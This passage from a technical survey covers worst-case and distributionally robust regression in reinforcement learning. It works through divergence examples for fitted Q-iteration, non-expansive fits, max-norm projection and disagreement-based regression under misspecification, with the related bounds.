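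With a finite sample, the same freedom lets the adversary fit the noise in individual transitions. If no state-action pair occurs twice, the adversary can place all its weight on one transition, and the objective becomes the largest TD error in the sample. If the limit is on the mean of f² instead, the objective becomes the root-mean-square TD error, whose square is the biased loss from the double-sampling problem. The linear form removes the bias only if the weight class is too restricted to fit the noise.

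Zanette and Wainwright quantify this trade-off for evaluating a fixed policy. They scale the values to be at most 1 and keep every candidate Q that satisfies, for each weight function f in the class,

|sample mean of f · (TD error)| / √(sample mean of f² + κ) ≤ √(ρ/n)

Here n is the number of transitions, and κ is a small constant that limits the influence of weight functions supported by little data. For finite classes, ρ is roughly log(MN/δ), where M is the number of weight functions, N is the number of candidate value functions, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Adding weight functions imposes more constraints on Q but raises ρ, which loosens each constraint.

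We can obtain a sup-norm guarantee by including one weight function for every pair, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere. If a pair has probability p under μ, its constraint limits the Bellman error there to about √(ρ/(np)), provided that np is well above ρ. A million such functions add only about 14 to ρ, so the main difficulty is making np, the expected number of visits to the pair, large enough. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a value error of at most 0.1 takes a Bellman error of at most 0.001, which requires about 40 million visits to every pair when ρ = 40. This figure is an upper bound that ignores constants, but the method requires sampling each pair separately, as a table does, and so loses the main benefit of function approximation.

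Estimating a policy's return requires much less data. The error in the estimated return from the starting states equals the average Bellman error over the states and actions the policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. A single weight function, the ratio of the policy's visitation density to μ, can pick out that average. Zanette and Wainwright show that the amount of data needed then depends on the mean of this ratio under the policy, not its maximum. Their bound for choosing a policy resembles a 2020 result by Xie and Jiang, but it requires the data to cover only the policy used for comparison, whereas Xie and Jiang required coverage of every policy in the class.

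An estimate can give an accurate return even when its values are inaccurate. *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* gives an example in which the estimate is the same constant at every state-action pair. With the density ratio as the weight function, the objective is zero when that constant equals the policy's average reward divided by 1 − γ. The estimated return is then exactly right, even if the value at every pair is wrong.

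### Small Bellman errors with large value errors

Fujimoto and colleagues object to any use of the Bellman error as a substitute for the value error. On a finite dataset, infinitely many wrong functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. This happens in their example, where the data includes a transition into a state but none out of it. Worst-case training cannot rule out any of these functions, because their largest error on the data is zero.

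This objection does not apply if the data cover every state-action pair, because Q* is then the only exact solution and the value error goes to zero as the largest Bellman error does.

Their other objection, that value errors can offset each other in the Bellman equation, remains even with full coverage. In the sup norm, the value error can be anywhere from b/(1 + γ) to b/(1 − γ). Consider two states that lead to each other, with γ = 0.99, no rewards and true values of zero:

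| Estimated values | Largest Bellman error | Largest value error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.199 | 0.1 |

A learner that chooses between these two estimates by their worst Bellman error picks the one whose value error is ten times larger. The bound holds in both cases, but it is informative only when b is small compared with 1 − γ. A constant offset like the one in the first row does not affect a greedy policy, because it does not change the ranking of the actions.

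It is enough to cover a set of state-action pairs that the system cannot leave, provided the set includes every action available in each of its states. If the Bellman error is at most b throughout such a set, the value error there is at most b/(1 − γ), whatever the estimates are elsewhere. For the machine, only the full set of four rows qualifies, because each state can lead to the other and the maximum is taken over both actions in each.

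## Does fitted Q-iteration converge if every regression step is made worst-case?

The most literal way to put DRO into fitted Q-iteration is to keep the rounds and replace each least-squares fit with the function whose largest error is smallest:

Qₖ₊₁ = the function f in the class that minimises the sup norm of f − TQₖ

CVaR training approaches the worst-case fit as α goes to zero, provided the data cover every state-action pair. Suppose the learner knows the expected target at every pair, so noise and missing data play no role. The Q-values can still diverge under the worst-case fit, even when the function class contains Q*.

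### At most 2γ per round

Let e be the sup-norm value error of the current estimate Qₖ, and let the class contain Q*.

1. T is a γ-contraction that leaves Q* unchanged, so the targets TQₖ are within γe of Q* at every pair.
2. Q* is one of the functions the fit could choose, and it misses the targets by at most γe. The function with the smallest largest error can do no worse, so it also misses them by at most γe.
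3. The new estimate is therefore within γe of the targets, which are within γe of Q*. The new value error is at most 2γe.

For γ below 1/2, the error shrinks every round and goes to zero, so realizability alone is enough for uniform convergence. If the class only comes within ε of Q*, the same steps show that an error of e becomes at most 2γe + ε after one round, and the long-run error is at most ε/(1 − 2γ). But a discount factor below 1/2 means an effective horizon of less than two steps. At γ = 0.99, the bound allows the error to grow by a factor of 1.98 per round.

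### The two-state example diverges sooner

A bound that allows growth does not prove that growth happens, so we return to the example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, with estimates (w, 2w), targets (2γw, 2γw) and true values of zero. Take w > 0. A new weight w′ misses the target by 2γw − w′ at state 1 and by 2w′ − 2γw at state 2. Raising w′ reduces the first error and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

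2γw − w′ = 2w′ − 2γw, which gives w′ = (4γ/3)w

With worst-case regression, the values diverge when γ is above 3/4, whereas with equally weighted least squares they diverge only above 5/6. At γ = 0.99, each round of worst-case regression multiplies the weight by 1.32, so a weight that starts at 1 grows to about a trillion after 100 rounds, compared with 30 million under least squares.

This happens because the adversary puts more weight on state 1, which has the larger error under equal weights and is also the state whose data make the values grow. Least squares with weight p on state 1 multiplies w by γ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p). Setting this factor equal to 4γ/3 gives p = 2/3, so the adversary puts 2/3 of the weight on state 1 and 1/3 on state 2.

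A milder adversary still does some damage, but less. With squared loss and equal weights in the data, CVaR at α = 0.9 lets the adversary raise the weight of state 1 from 1/2 to 1/(2 · 0.9) = 5/9. The factor becomes γ(4 − 10/9)/(4 − 15/9) = 26γ/21, or about 1.238γ. The errors are 0.76γw at state 1 and 0.48γw at state 2, so the adversary does put the extra weight on state 1.

| Objective | Weight on state 1 | Factor per round | Diverges for γ above |
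|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (α = 1) | 0.5 | 1.2γ | 0.833 |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 0.556 | 1.238γ | 0.808 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 0.625 | 1.294γ | 0.773 |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 or less | 0.667 | 1.333γ | 0.75 |

Lowering α below 0.75 changes nothing, because the two errors are already equal at a weight of 2/3 and the adversary gains nothing by increasing it further. Minimising the largest regret instead of the largest loss gives the same fit. Regret is largest when the adversary picks a single state, and the function class can match a single state's target exactly, so there is no unavoidable loss to subtract.

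The example also shows that DRO can make a stable learner diverge. Least squares is guaranteed to converge when it evaluates a fixed policy on that policy's own data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes this to two facts about the L2 norm weighted by the policy's stationary distribution. The policy's Bellman operator contracts in that norm, and the fit never increases a function's size in it. Reweighting the data makes the fit use a different norm. At γ = 0.99, on-policy data give state 1 only 1% of the weight, and least squares multiplies w by about 0.992 per round. Divergence begins when state 1 has 4% of the weight. CVaR lets the adversary raise the weight from 1% to 1%/α, which exceeds 4% once α falls below about a quarter, so a fairly ordinary choice such as α = 0.1 would make the algorithm diverge.

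How bad can it get? Change the class to (δw, w) with δ between 0 and 1, so that both targets are γw. Balancing the two errors as before gives

w′ = 2γ/(1 + δ) · w

With δ = 1/2, this factor is 4γ/3. As δ approaches zero, it approaches 2γ, so the bound in the three-step proof cannot be improved. For every γ above 1/2, some class that contains the true values therefore makes worst-case fitting diverge. The factor for equally weighted least squares never exceeds about 1.21γ on these classes. But when nearly all the data is on state 1, the least-squares factor is close to γ/δ, which grows without limit as δ approaches zero. Worst-case fitting therefore protects against a very bad training distribution, but it can do much worse than least squares on a good one.

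Szita and Lőrincz (2008) had already noted in *Factored Value Iteration Converges* that value iteration with a sup-norm fit in each round can diverge, and they contrast it with directly minimising the sup norm of the Bellman error. As we saw earlier, direct minimisation gives the correct answer, w = 0, in this example. The repeated fit uses the same function class and norm, but it keeps the targets fixed during each fit and then recomputes them from the new w.

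### Classes that nearly contain their targets

Both versions of the example are realizable but not Bellman complete. If the class is complete, the worst-case fit matches every target exactly, so each round is a step of value iteration and the error shrinks by a factor of γ. Least squares also matches the targets wherever the data have positive weight, so DRO offers no improvement when the class is complete and the targets are known.

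DRO is more useful when completeness holds only approximately. Suppose that for every Q in the class, some function in the class is within ε of TQ at every state-action pair. The worst-case fit finds a function at least that close, so the long-run value error is at most ε/(1 − γ). With d features, least squares on an optimal design guarantees only an error of at most (1 + √d)ε per round. For d = 100, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound on the long-run value error is 0.1 for the worst-case fit and 1.1 for least squares.

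Jamieson, in lectures on statistical reinforcement learning, lists two requirements for fitted Q-iteration: a bounded concentrability coefficient and a small inherent Bellman error. The worst-case fit removes the first requirement only because we assumed that the learner knows the target everywhere. It still needs a small inherent Bellman error, now in the more demanding sup norm. The same assumption means that the known lower bounds on the √d factor do not apply, since they concern learners that see a small share of the state-action pairs.

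### Fits that never expand distances

Completeness is a condition on the class and the decision problem together, but a condition on the fit alone can also restore convergence. A fit is a non-expansion if changing the targets by at most d at every state changes the fitted values by at most d at every state. T followed by such a fit is still a γ-contraction, so the values converge from any starting point.

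The averagers mentioned earlier are the best-known case. Their fitted values are weighted sums of the targets, with non-negative weights that add up to at most 1. Tables with one value per group of states also qualify. Gordon showed that the approximate algorithm is then an exact algorithm for a different environment. We can picture the system in that environment jumping at random to another state before each decision, with the averager's weights as probabilities. Value iteration converges there for the usual reason, but to the optimal values of the altered environment. Gordon's *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning* (1995) also gives convergence results for two algorithms that approximate the Q-function.

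How far the limit is from the truth depends on what the fit does to the true values. Szita and Lőrincz prove that for any non-expansion

sup norm of (limit − V*) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · sup norm of (fit of V* − V*)

The values converge to V* if the fit leaves V* unchanged and never expands distances between value functions. The worst-case fit leaves V* unchanged whenever the function class contains it, but can expand distances. Averagers never expand distances, but their smoothing usually changes V*.

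When each group of states shares one value, the two requirements conflict less, and worst-case fitting helps. Minimizing the largest error gives each group the midpoint between its highest and lowest targets. If no target moves by more than d, the highest and lowest targets each move by at most d, and so does the midpoint. The fit is therefore a non-expansion, and the values converge for every γ. If the optimal values within a group differ by at most ε, the midpoint is within ε/2 of all of them, so the limit is within ε/(2(1 − γ)) of V*. This is half the bound that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give for arbitrary sampling weights.

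With γ = 1/2, the machine's optimal values are 8 when good and 4 when worn. If both states must share one value c, the regression targets are 6 + c/2 and 1 + c/2. The midpoint rule converges to c = 7, with a largest error of 3, while least squares with 90% of the data on the good state converges to c = 11, with a largest error of 7. The midpoint rule needs expected targets, though, because with single noisy samples it would return the midpoint between the two most extreme draws.

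Convergence is harder to guarantee with linear regression. Lizotte (2011), in *Convergent Fitted Value Iteration with Linear Function Approximation*, looks for the linear fit closest to least squares among those where, for every fitted value, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. This constraint guarantees convergence, and it allows a larger family of fits than the averagers because weights can be negative. But it makes the fit worse. On 25 points from a noisy cubic curve, the root-mean-square error rose from 6.68 with ordinary least squares to 13.60 under this constraint, and to 16.52 when Lizotte also required non-negative weights.

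Lizotte tested the method on a slightly modified version of the two-state example, in which state 2 leads to a third state of value zero with probability 0.1 and the first two states pay a reward of 1. At γ = 0.95, the true values are 7.55 and 6.90, least squares diverges, and a worst-case fit would multiply its errors by about 1.2 per round. Lizotte's method converges to 4.41 and 8.82. Its largest error is 3.14, at state 1. Most of this error comes from the function class, because every function of the form (w, 2w) is off by at least 2.74 at one of the two states.

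Preventing the worst-case fit from growing does not guarantee that it is a non-expansion. Szita and Lőrincz propose the constraint that the largest fitted value may not exceed the largest target in absolute value. This is enough to make a linear fit a non-expansion, but the worst-case fit is not linear. Lizotte points out, about an early version of his own method, that such a constraint is not enough for a non-linear fit.

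In a variant of the two-state example, γ = 0.99 and the reward is −0.98 in state 1 and 0.02 in state 2, so the true values are 1 and 2, and w = 1 represents them exactly. If w starts at 0.9, the constrained worst-case fit moves it to 0.868, and its distance from 1 keeps growing by a factor of 1.32 per round until the constraint starts to bind. The weight then settles at −49, where the targets are −98 and −97 and the fitted values are −49 and −98. The algorithm therefore converges to an estimate that is wrong by 100 in state 2, even though the function class contains the true values.

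Szita and Lőrincz also claim that minimising the mean absolute error never expands distances, but this is false in general. With one weight, features (1, 1, 1, 1, 3) and targets (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), the best weight is 1 and the last fitted value is 3. All-zero targets give all-zero fitted values, so a maximum difference of 1 between the targets becomes 3 between the fitted values. Their main algorithm does not depend on either claim, because it rescales the weights of a linear fit until the absolute weights for each fitted value add up to 1.

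Later work keeps the same conditions. Jain and Sharma use nearest-neighbour fits in a sample-based value iteration and allow other non-parametric fits only if they are non-expansive. *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that projected value iteration converges under several assumptions, but states that one of them fails in the sup norm for general discounted problems. *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration* partially relaxes the conditions. Its errors grow linearly with the number of rounds, instead of exponentially, if every state's features are a weighted average of the features of chosen anchor states. This may require a great many anchors in high dimensions.

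### Max-norm projection in factored problems

Sup-norm (or max-norm) fitting has a longer history in planning, where the transition probabilities are known. In *Max-Norm Projections for Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001) presented the first approximate versions of value iteration and policy iteration that use it. They chose this fitting because it directly optimises the quantity in the best error bounds.

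The fit is a linear program that minimises a number b, subject to the estimate being within b of the target in every state. The number of constraints makes this difficult, because a factored problem describes its state by many variables, and 40 yes-or-no variables already make about a trillion states. Guestrin and colleagues solve the program without listing the states, using the fact that each variable's next value depends on only a few others and each feature involves only a few variables.

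The value-iteration version is the repeated worst-case fit from the start of this section, so it can diverge in the same way. Policy iteration is safer because its fitted values stay bounded. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) fixes a policy in each round and then fits its values. Fixing the policy removes the maximum from the Bellman operator, so a linear program can minimise the largest Bellman error while varying the weights on both sides of the equation. Setting all weights to zero gives a Bellman error no larger than the largest reward R, so the best fit has an error of at most R and its values stay within R/(1 − γ) of the policy's true values.

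The policies can still keep changing from round to round, and at γ = 0.99 the classical bound on their loss is still 19,800 times the approximation error.

### An adversary that chooses where the policy goes

*Approximate Dynamic Programming By Minimizing Distributionally Robust Bounds* (Petrik, 2012) does not use rounds of regression. Its uncertain distribution is the policy's occupancy, the share of discounted time the policy spends on each state-action pair. A policy's expected return is its average reward under this distribution, divided by 1 − γ.

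In the true occupancy, the weight on each state equals (1 − γ) times its starting probability plus γ times the weight that flows in. This gives one balance equation per state, but Petrik keeps only one combination of these equations per feature. The ambiguity set contains every distribution that satisfies the combined equations and agrees with the policy's choice of actions. The true occupancy is in this set, so the lowest return over the set is a lower bound on the true return. The method picks the policy with the highest lower bound. Because it doesn't repeatedly fit a value function to changing targets, it can't diverge the way fitted Q-iteration can.

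In the machine example, the policy that Petrik's method chooses depends on the features. Suppose the machine starts in the good state, γ = 0.99, and the only feature is a constant. The balance equations then require only that the weights add up to 1, so the adversary puts all the weight on the policy's lowest reward. That reward is 0 for the optimal policy, which repairs a worn machine, and 1 for the policy that always runs it. The method therefore chooses to always run the machine, which earns 105 instead of the optimal 301.5. With one feature per state, the set contains only the true occupancy, and the method finds the optimal policy.

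Petrik's first theorem bounds the average loss over the starting states by 2/(1 − γ) times the smallest sup-norm Bellman error in the class. This improves on the bound for policy iteration by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ). The bound for minimising the worst Bellman error directly has the same form, but holds from every state. In the machine example, the best constant is 350, with a Bellman error of 2.5, so the bound is 500, compared with an actual loss of 196.5.

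The machine is a counterexample to a second theorem, which would be much stronger because its bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ). The theorem bounds the loss by the average distance, over the starting states, between V* and the nearest function in the class that is nowhere above V*. The machine's optimal values are 301.5 and 298.5, so the highest such constant is 298.5, and the theorem would limit the loss to 3. The proof starts with functions v that are nowhere above the value of taking one step of the optimal policy and then receiving v. It then replaces them with all functions nowhere above V*, which is a larger set. The argument holds with the narrower condition, but the bound for the machine becomes 301.5, which guarantees nothing.

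Petrik's third theorem replaces the sup-norm Bellman error with a mean absolute error, multiplied by a concentrability coefficient C. The theorem applies to a version of the method that also limits how much weight the adversary can put on each state. The user has to know this limit in advance, because it cannot be determined from the samples.

All three theorems concern the policy's average loss from a given starting distribution, so they don't bound the values at individual states, even where they hold. Finding the best policy is also NP-complete in the number of samples and features. Petrik solved it as a mixed-integer program and limited every method in the comparison to 60 seconds. On a pole-balancing task with ten features, the mixed-integer method kept the pole up for longer than least-squares policy iteration and two methods based on mathematical programming did, with almost no variation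 over five runs. It also earned the highest returns on a 30-state chain with 1,000 random starting distributions. Both problems are small, and each sampled state-action pair adds a yes-or-no variable to the program.

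## Can robust regression stop approximation errors from growing when the distribution shifts?

Suppose no function in a class matches a regression target exactly, but one is within 0.05 of it at every input. With unlimited data, least squares does at least as well as that function on the training distribution, but its root-mean-square (RMS) error on a different distribution can be ten times as large. Amortila and colleagues call this growth misspecification amplification, and their main result is a form of worst-case regression that prevents it.

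Value learning can have this problem because Bellman targets usually lie somewhat outside the function class, and the greedy policy visits state-action pairs in different proportions from those in the training data.

### A predictor with all its errors in one place

The learner receives n examples (x, y) from a training distribution. Let f*(x) be the expected target at x. The test error is the mean squared distance between the fit and f* under a test distribution. Amortila and colleagues assume that:

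- f* is the same under both distributions, which differ only in how often each input occurs;
- no input is more than C times as likely under the test distribution as under the training distribution;
- the class F is finite and contains a function f̄ with |f̄(x) − f*(x)| ≤ ε∞ at every x.

Predictions and targets are also bounded. The learner knows nothing else about the test distribution, and an adversary may choose it after seeing the fit.

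With unlimited data, the training error of least squares is at most ε∞², because f̄'s training error is at most ε∞². The density-ratio argument then limits the test error to C·ε∞². Amortila and colleagues show with a class of two functions that least squares can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1 and let y be a fair coin flip, so that f* is 0.5 everywhere. Let ε∞ = 0.05 and C = 100, with a test distribution that is uniform on the first 1% of the interval.

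| Predictor | Prediction on the first 1% | Prediction elsewhere | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f̄ | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Bad predictor | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.0024 | 0.24 |

Least squares picks the bad predictor because its training error is slightly lower, and more data cannot change that. The test error approaches C·ε∞² = 0.25 as the 0.99 approaches 1.

The example also shows why the class must contain a function that is close to f* at every input. If we remove f̄, the remaining function is still within 0.05 of f* in RMS on the training distribution. But any method that returns a member of the class then has a test error of 0.24.

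Mixing the two predictors only reduces the test error. The star algorithm, which looks for the best weighted average of two functions, gives them equal weight when their training errors are equal. Its test error is then (√C + 1)²ε∞²/4, or about 0.076, and still grows roughly in proportion to C.

Minimising the largest absolute error would select f̄ here, but Amortila and colleagues note that it can pick the wrong function when the noise is skewed, as in the earlier example of ten noisy observations at a single input. CVaR training with α = 1/C = 0.01 has the same weakness.

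Minimax regret removes the noise, at least with unlimited data. Under any permitted test distribution, the regret of f̄ is at most ε∞², so the function with the smallest worst-case regret has a test error of at most 2ε∞². With a finite sample, however, an adversary that can reweight the inputs freely will fit the noise in individual examples. Amortila and colleagues point out that robust optimisation needs more data when the set of distributions is more complex. Their method therefore still uses regret but gives the adversary far fewer choices.

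### Comparing candidates only where they disagree

Disagreement-based regression (DBR) solves

minimise over f in F: the maximum over g in F of (1/n) · Σ W(xᵢ) · [(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²]

where W(x) is 1 if |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ and 0 otherwise. For each candidate f, the adversary picks a comparator g. The filter W keeps only the inputs where f and g differ by at least τ, and the score is f's excess loss over g on those inputs. The adversary can thus choose among at most |F| regions for each candidate, instead of every possible reweighting of the data.

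The filter is the only difference from least squares. Without it, the maximum would equal f's average loss minus the smallest average loss in the class, so minimising it over f would give the least-squares fit.

In the coin-flip example with τ = 3ε∞ = 0.15, the filter drops the 99% of the interval where the two predictors differ by only 0.05, which is where the bad predictor gained its advantage. It keeps the first 1%, where they differ by 0.44. There, the bad predictor's squared error exceeds that of f̄ by about 0.24, which gives the bad predictor a score of about 0.0024. The worst score of f̄ is zero, which occurs when the adversary compares it with itself, so DBR picks f̄.

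Ignoring the other inputs, where f is within 3ε∞ of f̄, does little harm. At those inputs, f is within 4ε∞ of f*, and even f̄ may differ from f* by ε∞.

As in minimax regret, subtracting the comparator's loss removes the noise. This matters here because each comparator selects a different region, and the regions can differ in size and noise level.

### The proof in three steps

Let L(f; g) be the score of f against g with unlimited data, and let L̂(f; g) be the score on the sample. Swapping f and g changes only the sign of each score.

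1. **No candidate beats f̄ where the two disagree.** At an input that passes the filter, f differs from f̄ by at least τ, and f̄ is within ε∞ of f*. The error of f is therefore at least τ − ε∞. If τ ≥ 2ε∞, this is at least as large as the error of f̄, and the expected squared loss of f exceeds that of f̄ by at least (τ − ε∞)² − ε∞² = τ² − 2τε∞ ≥ 0. Hence L(f; f̄) ≥ 0 for every f, and L(f̄; g) ≤ 0 for every g.
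2. **The sample scores are reliable.** If τ ≥ 3ε∞, the error of f at a kept input is at least twice that of f̄. For predictions and targets between 0 and 1, the variance of the filtered loss difference is then at most 12 times its mean, so a small expected score also has little noise. Bernstein's inequality, which gives tighter bounds for averages with low variance, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, L(f; f̄) ≤ 2L̂(f; f̄) + s for every f, where s = 80 · ln(2|F|/δ)/(3n). Exchanging the functions gives L̂(f̄; g) ≤ (L(f̄; g) + s)/2.
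3. **The DBR solution is nearly as good as f̄.** By the first two steps, the worst sample score of f̄ is at most s/2. The solution f̂ has the smallest worst sample score in the class, so its score against f̄ is also at most s/2. Step 2 then gives L(f̂; f̄) ≤ 2 · s/2 + s = 2s.

The test error follows by splitting the inputs at an error of 4ε∞, with τ = 3ε∞. Inputs with smaller errors contribute at most 16ε∞². At inputs with larger errors, f̂ differs from f̄ by at least 3ε∞, so these inputs pass the filter. By step 3, the training average of their squared error in excess of ε∞² is at most 2s, and the change of distribution multiplies that average by at most C. Adding the remaining ε∞² gives

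test error ≤ 17ε∞² + C · 160 · ln(2|F|/δ)/(3n)

With robust regression, C multiplies only the statistical term, which goes to zero as n grows. Least squares also multiplies the approximation error by C, and that error does not go to zero with more data.

### What the bound is worth

With ε∞ = 0.05, C = 100 and unlimited data, DBR's mean squared error is at most 17 · 0.0025 = 0.0425, compared with up to 0.25 for least squares. The corresponding RMS errors are 0.21 and 0.5, while f̄ has an error of at most 0.05. Since the mean squared error of least squares never exceeds C·ε∞² with unlimited data, DBR has the better guarantee only when C is above 17.

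For a class of a million functions and δ = 5%, the statistical term is about 93,000/n, so reducing it to 0.0425 takes about 2.2 million examples.

Setting τ = 2ε∞ lowers the factor from 17 to 10, but the statistical term then shrinks as n^(−1/2) instead of 1/n. Amortila and colleagues do not know the best possible factor. They also extend the method to an unknown ε∞ by trying thresholds that are powers of two. The guarantee holds for the smallest of these that is at least 3ε∞, which is below 6ε∞, so the limit on the test error is at most 50ε∞².

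The proof also bounds how common large errors are. In the example with a million functions, the share of training inputs where the fit is off by at least 4ε∞ = 0.2 is at most about 25,000/n, or 2.5% with a million examples. Errors within that share can be any size, so this is not a sup-norm bound.

With finitely many inputs, we can turn this bound into a uniform one. If the rarest input has probability p, the total probability of the inputs that are off by 0.2 or more falls below p once n exceeds about 25,000/p, so no input can be that far off. But the sample would then contain about 25,000 examples of the rarest input, and the average of that many targets between 0 and 1 has a standard error of about 0.003 or less. A table of each input's average target would therefore do much better in the sup norm with the same data.

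### Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

For offline learning, Amortila and colleagues add the filter to the minimax algorithm of Antos and colleagues and of Chen and Jiang, which searches for one function with a small Bellman error. For each candidate f, the algorithm computes the targets r + γ max f(s′,a′) from f itself and compares the squared loss of f with the smallest loss that any g in the class achieves on the same targets. The variance of the targets appears in both losses and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference estimates the squared Bellman error without a second sample of the next state. Like direct minimisation of the Bellman error, the algorithm has no rounds of fitting that could diverge.

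The theorem requires approximate completeness. For every f in the class, some g in the class must be within ε∞ of Tf at every state-action pair, and some f̄ must be within ε∞ of its own target Tf̄. The data must also have a finite concentrability coefficient C for the greedy policies of the class. The proof uses the same coverage for the optimal policy, which may not be greedy for any function in a misspecified class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy then satisfies

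policy loss ≤ constant · [ε∞ + √(C · ln(|F|/δ)/n)] / (1 − γ)

The corresponding bound for the original minimax algorithm has ε∞√C in place of ε∞. The proof shows that the average absolute Bellman error under any relevant policy is at most 4ε∞ plus the statistical term. The policy loss is at most the sum of these averages under the optimal and learned policies, divided by 1 − γ. With unlimited data, the statistical term vanishes and the bound is 8ε∞/(1 − γ). If values lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε∞ = 0.0001, this bound is 0.08. With C = 100, an extra factor of √C would raise it to 0.8, close to the maximum possible loss of 1.

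The regression bound assumes that values are at most 1. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can reach 1/(1 − γ), and rescaling them adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ) to the statistical term.

The theorem bounds only the average loss over the starting states, so it guarantees the weaker kind of near-optimal policy. Bounding the value error requires enough data to bring the Bellman error below 4ε∞ at every state-action pair. The value error is then at most 4ε∞/(1 − γ). As in plain regression, collecting enough data takes many visits to the rarest pair.

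### Exploration and coverability

An online learner collects its own data, so it has no fixed training distribution whose coverage we could measure in advance. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) instead defines the coverability coefficient C_cov, the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. C_cov depends on the environment and the policies under consideration, and it never exceeds the number of state-action pairs.

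C_cov can be far smaller. For example, a video game might have 50 hidden states, four actions and millions of possible screen images, each belonging to one hidden state. An ideal dataset gives equal weight to each of the 200 combinations of hidden state and action, and shows the images of each hidden state in their natural proportions. No policy can then produce any image-action pair more than 200 times as often as the dataset does, so C_cov is at most 200, however many images there are.

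Xie and colleagues prove that a learner can benefit from low coverability without knowing the ideal distribution. They analyse GOLF, an algorithm by Jin and colleagues that repeats the following steps:

1. Keep every value function whose squared loss on its own Bellman targets is close to the smallest loss that any function in the class achieves on those targets.
2. Among these, choose the function that predicts the highest return from the starting state.
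3. Follow its greedy policy for one episode and add the transitions to the data.

The total reward per episode is at most 1. Under exact completeness, the regret (the total shortfall from the optimal policy) over T episodes of H steps is of order H√(C_cov · T), up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore goes to zero as T grows.

Coverability limits how often the learner can encounter pairs that its past data barely cover. No policy visits a pair more than C_cov times as often as the ideal distribution does, so at each of the H steps these encounters add at most 2C_cov to the total regret. For the other pairs, the past data provide enough coverage for the density-ratio argument to apply.

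Amortila and colleagues add the DBR filter to step 1 and assume approximate instead of exact completeness. Their regret bound is

regret ≤ constant · [ε∞HT + H√(C_cov · T · ln(TH|F|/δ) · ln T)]

In the long run, the average loss per episode is of order ε∞H and does not depend on C_cov. With H = 20 and ε∞ = 0.001, this is 0.02 times a constant. The game's coverability would allow an amplification factor of √200, which would raise the loss to 0.28 times the same constant. Like the offline theorem, this result concerns the policy and gives little information about values at pairs the learner rarely visits.

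Researchers still use coverability as a condition for exploration. For example, *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses it for learning under privacy constraints.

### Where amplification is unavoidable

Concentrability compares how often the data and a policy visit each state-action pair. A weaker condition compares only the errors that functions in the class can make. For each f, let g be the function in the class that approximates Tf. The Bellman transfer coefficient is the largest factor by which the mean squared difference between f and g can grow when we move from the training data to a policy's distribution. It is never larger than the concentrability coefficient. For a linear class, it is finite whenever the data cover every direction in feature space, even if they miss most states.

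Under this weaker condition, no algorithm can avoid amplification. Amortila and colleagues explain that the √d lower bounds for linear classes extend to offline learning, where they imply an unavoidable error of order ε∞ times the square root of the transfer coefficient. Under concentrability, DBR avoids such a factor and needs only polynomially many samples in C. They describe DBR as the first method to achieve both.

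The bandit from the lower-bound argument, with 10,000 features and 72 billion arms, shows why the two results are compatible. An optimal design keeps the transfer coefficient at or below 10,000, but the concentrability coefficient is at least 72 billion because any data distribution gives some arm at most one 72-billionth of the weight. DBR would avoid amplification there, but only with a sample that grows in proportion to the number of arms, which is enough data to try every arm.

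The same division appears in online learning. Measures such as Bellman rank and the Bellman-eluder dimension describe how much Bellman errors under some policies determine those under others. If such a measure equals d, every sample-efficient algorithm loses on the order of ε∞√d per episode in the worst case. As in the bandit, the restriction to sample-efficient algorithms excludes tabular learners. Low coverability removes the √d factor.

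Xie and colleagues prove that data covering only the optimal policy can be enough for offline learning, but the existence of such a data distribution does not make online exploration efficient.

### An objective without a practical algorithm

DBR does not appear to be computationally tractable. Its objective is neither smooth nor convex because the filter includes or excludes an input depending on whether |f − g| crosses τ. Checking every pair of functions is possible only for small classes, since a million functions make a trillion pairs. A linear model with 20 weights, each limited to 100 values, gives 10⁴⁰ functions. The data requirement is still modest because ln(10⁴⁰) is only 92, but checking about 10⁸⁰ pairs is infeasible.

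The restriction to finite classes is less serious in theory. If a finite grid contains a function within η of every member of an infinite class at every input, we can run DBR on the grid and replace ε∞ with ε∞ + η. Linear models with bounded features and weights have such a grid, but some classes do not. Using a grid also doesn't make the computation easier.

Amortila and colleagues report no experiments. They list as open questions how common and how harmful amplification is in practice, and whether similar methods would help deep reinforcement learning.

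No efficient version of DBR, and no improvement on its factors of 17 and 10, seems to have appeared by October 2026. Related work changes the problem in other ways:

- Adil and Blasiok (2026), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, give efficient algorithms for estimating the average of a function under the test distribution, which is an easier task than approximating the function itself.
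- *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) covers kernel methods, which are infinite classes, but weights the data by the density ratio and so needs to know the test distribution.
- Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, also assume a good approximation at every state-action pair. Their algorithms penalise departures from a reference policy, use finite classes and take the size of the misspecification as an input. They cite DBR only as a complementary tool.

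Some approximation errors are easier to remove. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study one-step decisions and fit the difference between the rewards of two actions in the same context, instead of each reward separately. For finite classes, this eliminates the misspecification term if the class is wrong only by an amount that depends on the context and not on the action. Such an error shifts every action's reward equally, so it never affects the greedy choice. For linear classes, neither approach is always better, because fitting differences can increase the variance.

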